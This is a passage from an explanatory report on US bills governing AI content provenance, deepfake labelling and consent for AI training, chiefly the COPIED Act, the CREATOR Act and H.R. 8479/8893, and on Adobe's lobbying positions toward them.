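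In 2024 the Ansel Adams Trust complained that people were submitting AI images in the photographer's style to Adobe Stock, and criticised how Adobe had handled its complaints. Adobe later stopped searches for that style from returning results, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024). Under the bill, Adobe could probably avoid liability for such uploads by removing them when it received a valid notice. The safe harbour makes no exception for sites that earn money from the pictures. Adams died in 1984, so his heirs' protection would end in 2034 at the latest. The bill doesn't specify whether they could renew the right when its first ten years had passed before the right existed.

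The protection would also cover Adobe's competitors. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because they preferred one federal framework to differing state laws. Smith suspects that Adobe also sees a business in licensing artists' styles, which would fit the service Rao had described to the Senate.

The House referred the CREATOR Act to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. BillTrack50's *CREATOR Act* (2026) lists five sponsors and no later action, and there has been no sign of a hearing or vote since. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

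## What would the COPIED Act require, and what happened to it and other provenance bills?

On July 11, 2024, a year after Rao's testimony, three senators introduced the COPIED Act, which would stop large platforms from stripping provenance information. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote it with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The bill also contains a rule on AI training that goes well beyond what Rao had requested.

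### What the bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024) defines provenance information as "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information" about the origin and history of digital content. The bill doesn't mention C2PA, but a Content Credential would almost certainly meet this definition.

Under the COPIED Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would form a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for provenance records, watermarks and the detection of AI content. NIST would also run a research programme, prize competitions and a public education campaign.

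Starting two years after the bill became law, anyone commercially offering a tool made mainly for generating AI content, or for creating or substantially changing creative work, would have to let users attach provenance information. If a user attached it, the toolmaker would need reasonable safeguards against its removal. But users could decline, so someone making a deepfake could leave it off. The head of the National Music Publishers' Association was therefore wrong to say, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, that the bill "ensures that AI-generated content is clearly identified".

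The COPIED Act would bar any website or app with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users from removing or altering a provenance record, or separating it from the content so that users can't access the record. The only exception would be for research into the platform's own security. This ban would have no two-year delay. Everyone else would break the law only by knowingly removing a record to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice.

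Since 1998, copyright law has prohibited people from deleting an owner's name or terms of use when they know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide infringement. The sponsors were therefore wrong to claim that no existing law prohibited the removal of provenance information. But the knowledge requirement is hard to prove against a network that automatically strips this information from every file, and the COPIED Act would spare artists from having to prove it.

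The training rule would apply to any creative work with provenance information "attached to or associated with" it. Nobody could knowingly use such a work for a commercial purpose to train an AI system, or to generate AI content, without the owner's "express, informed consent". Anyone using the work would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. The rule would still apply if someone had illegally removed the provenance information and the developer knew or should have known about the removal.

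The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and state attorneys general could enforce the whole bill. Owners of marked works could sue over the removal of those marks or the use of their works to train AI, and recover their actual losses and legal fees. The CREATOR Act, by contrast, offers artists large statutory damages but no legal fees.

### One photograph, from the camera to a training set

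Suppose the photographer posts her signed picture of the flooded street to a large social network. The network could make a smaller copy for phones, but it would have to keep the provenance record accessible to viewers. If it only copied the old manifest into the new file, verification would fail because the smaller picture would no longer match the stored hash. The network could instead sign a new manifest that records the resizing, or link to the original, and it would not have to show a badge.

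An AI company's crawler then collects the picture. If the record is intact, the company needs the photographer's permission before it trains a commercial model on the picture. She doesn't have to set a Do Not Train tag, because any credential is enough, including one her camera attached automatically.

If the network strips the record anyway, she could sue the network, but her claim against the AI company would be harder to make. The company could hardly deny knowing that platforms strip credentials, since the Washington Post had found eight of them doing it. But it could argue that it could not tell which pictures had once carried credentials.

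Some stripping would also remain legal. A small forum below both size thresholds could delete the record, and a fan could post a screenshot, as long as neither act was part of a commercial deception. The training rule covers stripped works only when the stripping was illegal, so the AI company could probably use those copies. A durable credential might close this gap. If a watermark in the screenshot leads to a stored manifest, the photographer could argue that the manifest is still "associated with" her picture, though a court would have to decide.

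The photographer would first have to find out that the company had used her picture, and the bill doesn't require developers to disclose their training data. The TRAIN Act, a separate proposal, would give copyright owners access to training records, as Giella reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026). She would then have to prove what she had lost from the use of one picture among billions. A court order against further use might be worth more to her than the damages.

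### Adobe's recorded position

Neither the sponsors' 2024 release nor the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Organizations in Support of Cantwell-led COPIED Act* mentions Adobe. They quote groups representing actors, musicians, publishers and broadcasters, but no technology company. The 2025 release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, adds the Television Academy and a journalists' union but doesn't mention Adobe either.

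Two of Adobe's lobbying disclosures don't name the bill either. The one signed in January 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026) lists "content provenance" as a general subject, so Adobe's lobbyists may have discussed the COPIED Act without naming it. The one signed in July (also U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026) records support for the CREATOR Act and PADRA. Adobe spent $450,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), but that total covered many issues, from provenance to army procurement.

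Adobe did have contact with Heinrich, one of the sponsors, before the bill appeared. In November 2023, Adobe's Andy Parsons submitted a statement on digital transparency to a Senate forum on AI and elections, addressed to a group of senators that included Heinrich (Parsons, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). The statement is evidence that Adobe promoted provenance to him, but not that it supported the bill he later co-sponsored.

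None of these documents shows Adobe opposing the COPIED Act. The bill's training rule is a plausible reason for Adobe's silence, since the company has publicly endorsed other bills that suit it better.

### How the bill fits what Adobe wanted

The COPIED Act's ban on stripping provenance information closely matches what Rao requested in 2023. He also wanted platforms to display the information, but the Act requires only that users can access it.

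The training rule is much stricter than Rao's opt-out tag, because developers would need the owner's permission to train on any marked picture. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need in the age of AI* (2026) still describes credentials as a way for creators to indicate how they want AI developers to use their work. If most new cameras and phones signed pictures automatically, developers would need permission to train on most new photographs, which would conflict with Rao's call for wide access to data.

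The bill would also regulate Adobe's products. Photoshop and Firefly would have to offer provenance marking, which they already do. Adobe Stock would have to preserve credentials if it met either size threshold. Adobe's licences for Firefly's training pictures would help it comply with the consent rule, but some contributors uploaded their work before Adobe added AI training to its terms. If their pictures carried provenance information, a court might have to decide whether accepting the new terms counted as "express, informed consent".

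### Fair use and free speech

The training rule has no exception for fair use, so even if the courts decide that AI training is fair use, developers would need permission to train on marked pictures, though not on unmarked ones. The rule also covers training any system that uses "an algorithm", which could include a search engine's ranking software or a spam filter.

In a March 2026 policy framework, the Trump White House took the view that training AI on copyrighted material is legal, but asked Congress to leave the decision to the courts. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence, Giella reports.

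Supporters can reply that fair use limits copyright, and that Congress may create a separate duty with different limits. They would still have to justify the effect on speech. The rule covers generating content as well as training, so a satirist who used AI to turn a marked news photograph into a parody and sold it would need the photographer's consent. Congress could protect the satirist with a fair use exception, but AI companies would then argue that it covered their training. An exception limited to parody, criticism and similar uses would avoid that problem.

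The marking duty is easier to defend. Toolmakers would have to offer an option, and nobody would have to use it.

### Privacy

The name, time and location in a provenance record could endanger someone who films a protest or police violence. People could delete the record before posting, because the bill bans individuals from removing it only when the removal is deceptive, but they would have to know it was there.

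Read literally, the ban would stop a large network from deleting the GPS position from a posted picture, even if the photographer asked. The network also could not remove someone's home address from the picture's provenance record while leaving the picture online.

Other bills address privacy more fully than the COPIED Act does. The U.S. House's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) would have advisers consider guidance on how apps can warn users before they share provenance data and let them limit it. A 2025 Florida Senate bill would keep personal information out of provenance data unless the user chose to include it. Sponsors of the COPIED Act could borrow the Florida approach without weakening attribution much, since artists who wanted credit could choose to include their names.

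### Weak credentials and Adobe's advantage

Under the bill, platforms would have to preserve forged credentials along with genuine ones. Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of an AI picture signed with a Nikon camera. A platform that discovered the forgery could take down the whole picture, but it could delete the false credential alone only under a narrow exception for security research. NIST would study ways to prevent tampering, but the ban on removing credentials would take effect before it had finished.

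Forgery is less of a problem for the training rule, because a credential does not prove ownership. Someone who signed another person's photograph would not own it and so could not sue. But an AI company seeking permission might contact the wrong person.

Any provenance mandate could also favour the technology that Adobe helped create. The COPIED Act leaves the choice of standards to the NIST partnership, but C2PA already has a published standard and products that use it. The marking duty has no size threshold, so it would apply to a one-person business selling a photo app as well as to Adobe. Free software from the Content Authenticity Initiative would reduce the cost for small developers, but they would still have to build it into their products, as Adobe has already done.

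### The bill's return and second stall

Within a week of the bill's introduction, the law firm Mintz (2024) judged it unlikely to pass in that Congress. It lapsed in January 2025.

The same three senators reintroduced it on April 9, 2025, as S. 1396. Apart from the year in its title, the U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) has the same text as the original, so it did not address the objections about fair use or privacy. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas had replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee, with the power to set its agenda. Congress Docket's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* shows no action after the bill was referred to that committee on the day it was reintroduced. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1396* lists no companion bill in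 the House.

In March 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as an attempt to create the national law that the president wanted in place of state rules. Its provisions on marking and detecting AI content, as described in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, closely resemble the COPIED Act's. The draft would also make AI companies liable for some training on copyrighted work, although the White House asked Congress that same month to let the courts decide whether such training is legal.

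In late November 2026 S. 1396 was still only a proposal, facing the same January deadline as the CREATOR Act.

### The provenance bills Adobe endorsed

On April 24, 2026, Adobe endorsed the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, H.R. 8479. Its sponsors were Valerie Foushee, Don Beyer of Virginia and James Moylan of Guam. In *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI* (2026), from Foushee's office, Adobe's head of public policy, Jace Johnson, praised the bill's "balanced approach" to sharing responsibility between AI developers and platforms. Foushee went on to co-sponsor the CREATOR Act in June.

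H.R. 8479 would require AI tools to put a machine-readable disclosure in every image, video or sound recording they create or substantially modify. Platforms that meet the COPIED Act's size thresholds would have to show users that disclosure clearly and could not remove it. The FTC would write the detailed rules within two years, and companies could comply by following FTC-approved industry guidelines. This option would suit Adobe, because C2PA could propose such guidelines.

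The bill has no rule on training and gives artists no right to sue. It also protects provenance information only on AI content. If the photographer made her flood picture without AI, a network could still delete her name from the file. Adobe therefore endorsed a bill without the protection for artists' attribution that Rao had requested in 2023.

A second bill with the same title, H.R. 8893, has made more progress. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), which lists Adobe as a supporter. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026), which the committee adopted with changes, would not require anyone to disclose AI content, although Foushee said the bill would help ensure that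 Americans know when they are viewing it. The amendment directs NIST to support research and allows it to set up task forces on voluntary standards, but not to move money from other programmes to pay for them. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of support for binding duties. Modern Action, a bill tracker, lists that vote as the latest action.

| | COPIED Act (S. 1396) | H.R. 8479 | H.R. 8893 (committee substitute) |
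|---|---|---|---|
| **Marking AI content** | Tools must offer it; users decide | Mandatory for images, video and audio | Voluntary standards |
| **Large platforms** | May not strip provenance records | Must show AI disclosures and may not strip them | No duties |
| **AI training** | Owner's consent needed for marked works | No rule | No rule |
| **Enforcement** | FTC, states and owners | FTC | None |
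| **Adobe's position** | No endorsement in the sponsors' lists | Endorsed in April 2026 | Listed as a supporter in June 2026 |

Adobe also listed the REAL Act, H.R. 6571, in its July disclosure, without stating a position. That bill would make federal officials disclose AI content in their publications. The House sent it to the Oversight Committee in December 2025, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 6571*. Under the same heading, Adobe reported lobbying on annual defence bills and "content authenticity issues", but didn't identify any provenance provision it wanted. The disclosure doesn't mention the AI Labeling Act, which three senators reintroduced on June 25, 2026. That bill would require both visible and machine-readable labels on AI content, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026).

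California has already enacted a platform duty similar to the one Rao wanted. Under AB 853, signed in October 2025, large platforms must let users see provenance data and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. The law does not require consent for AI training. As enacted, its platform rules take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before S. 1396 is due to lapse.
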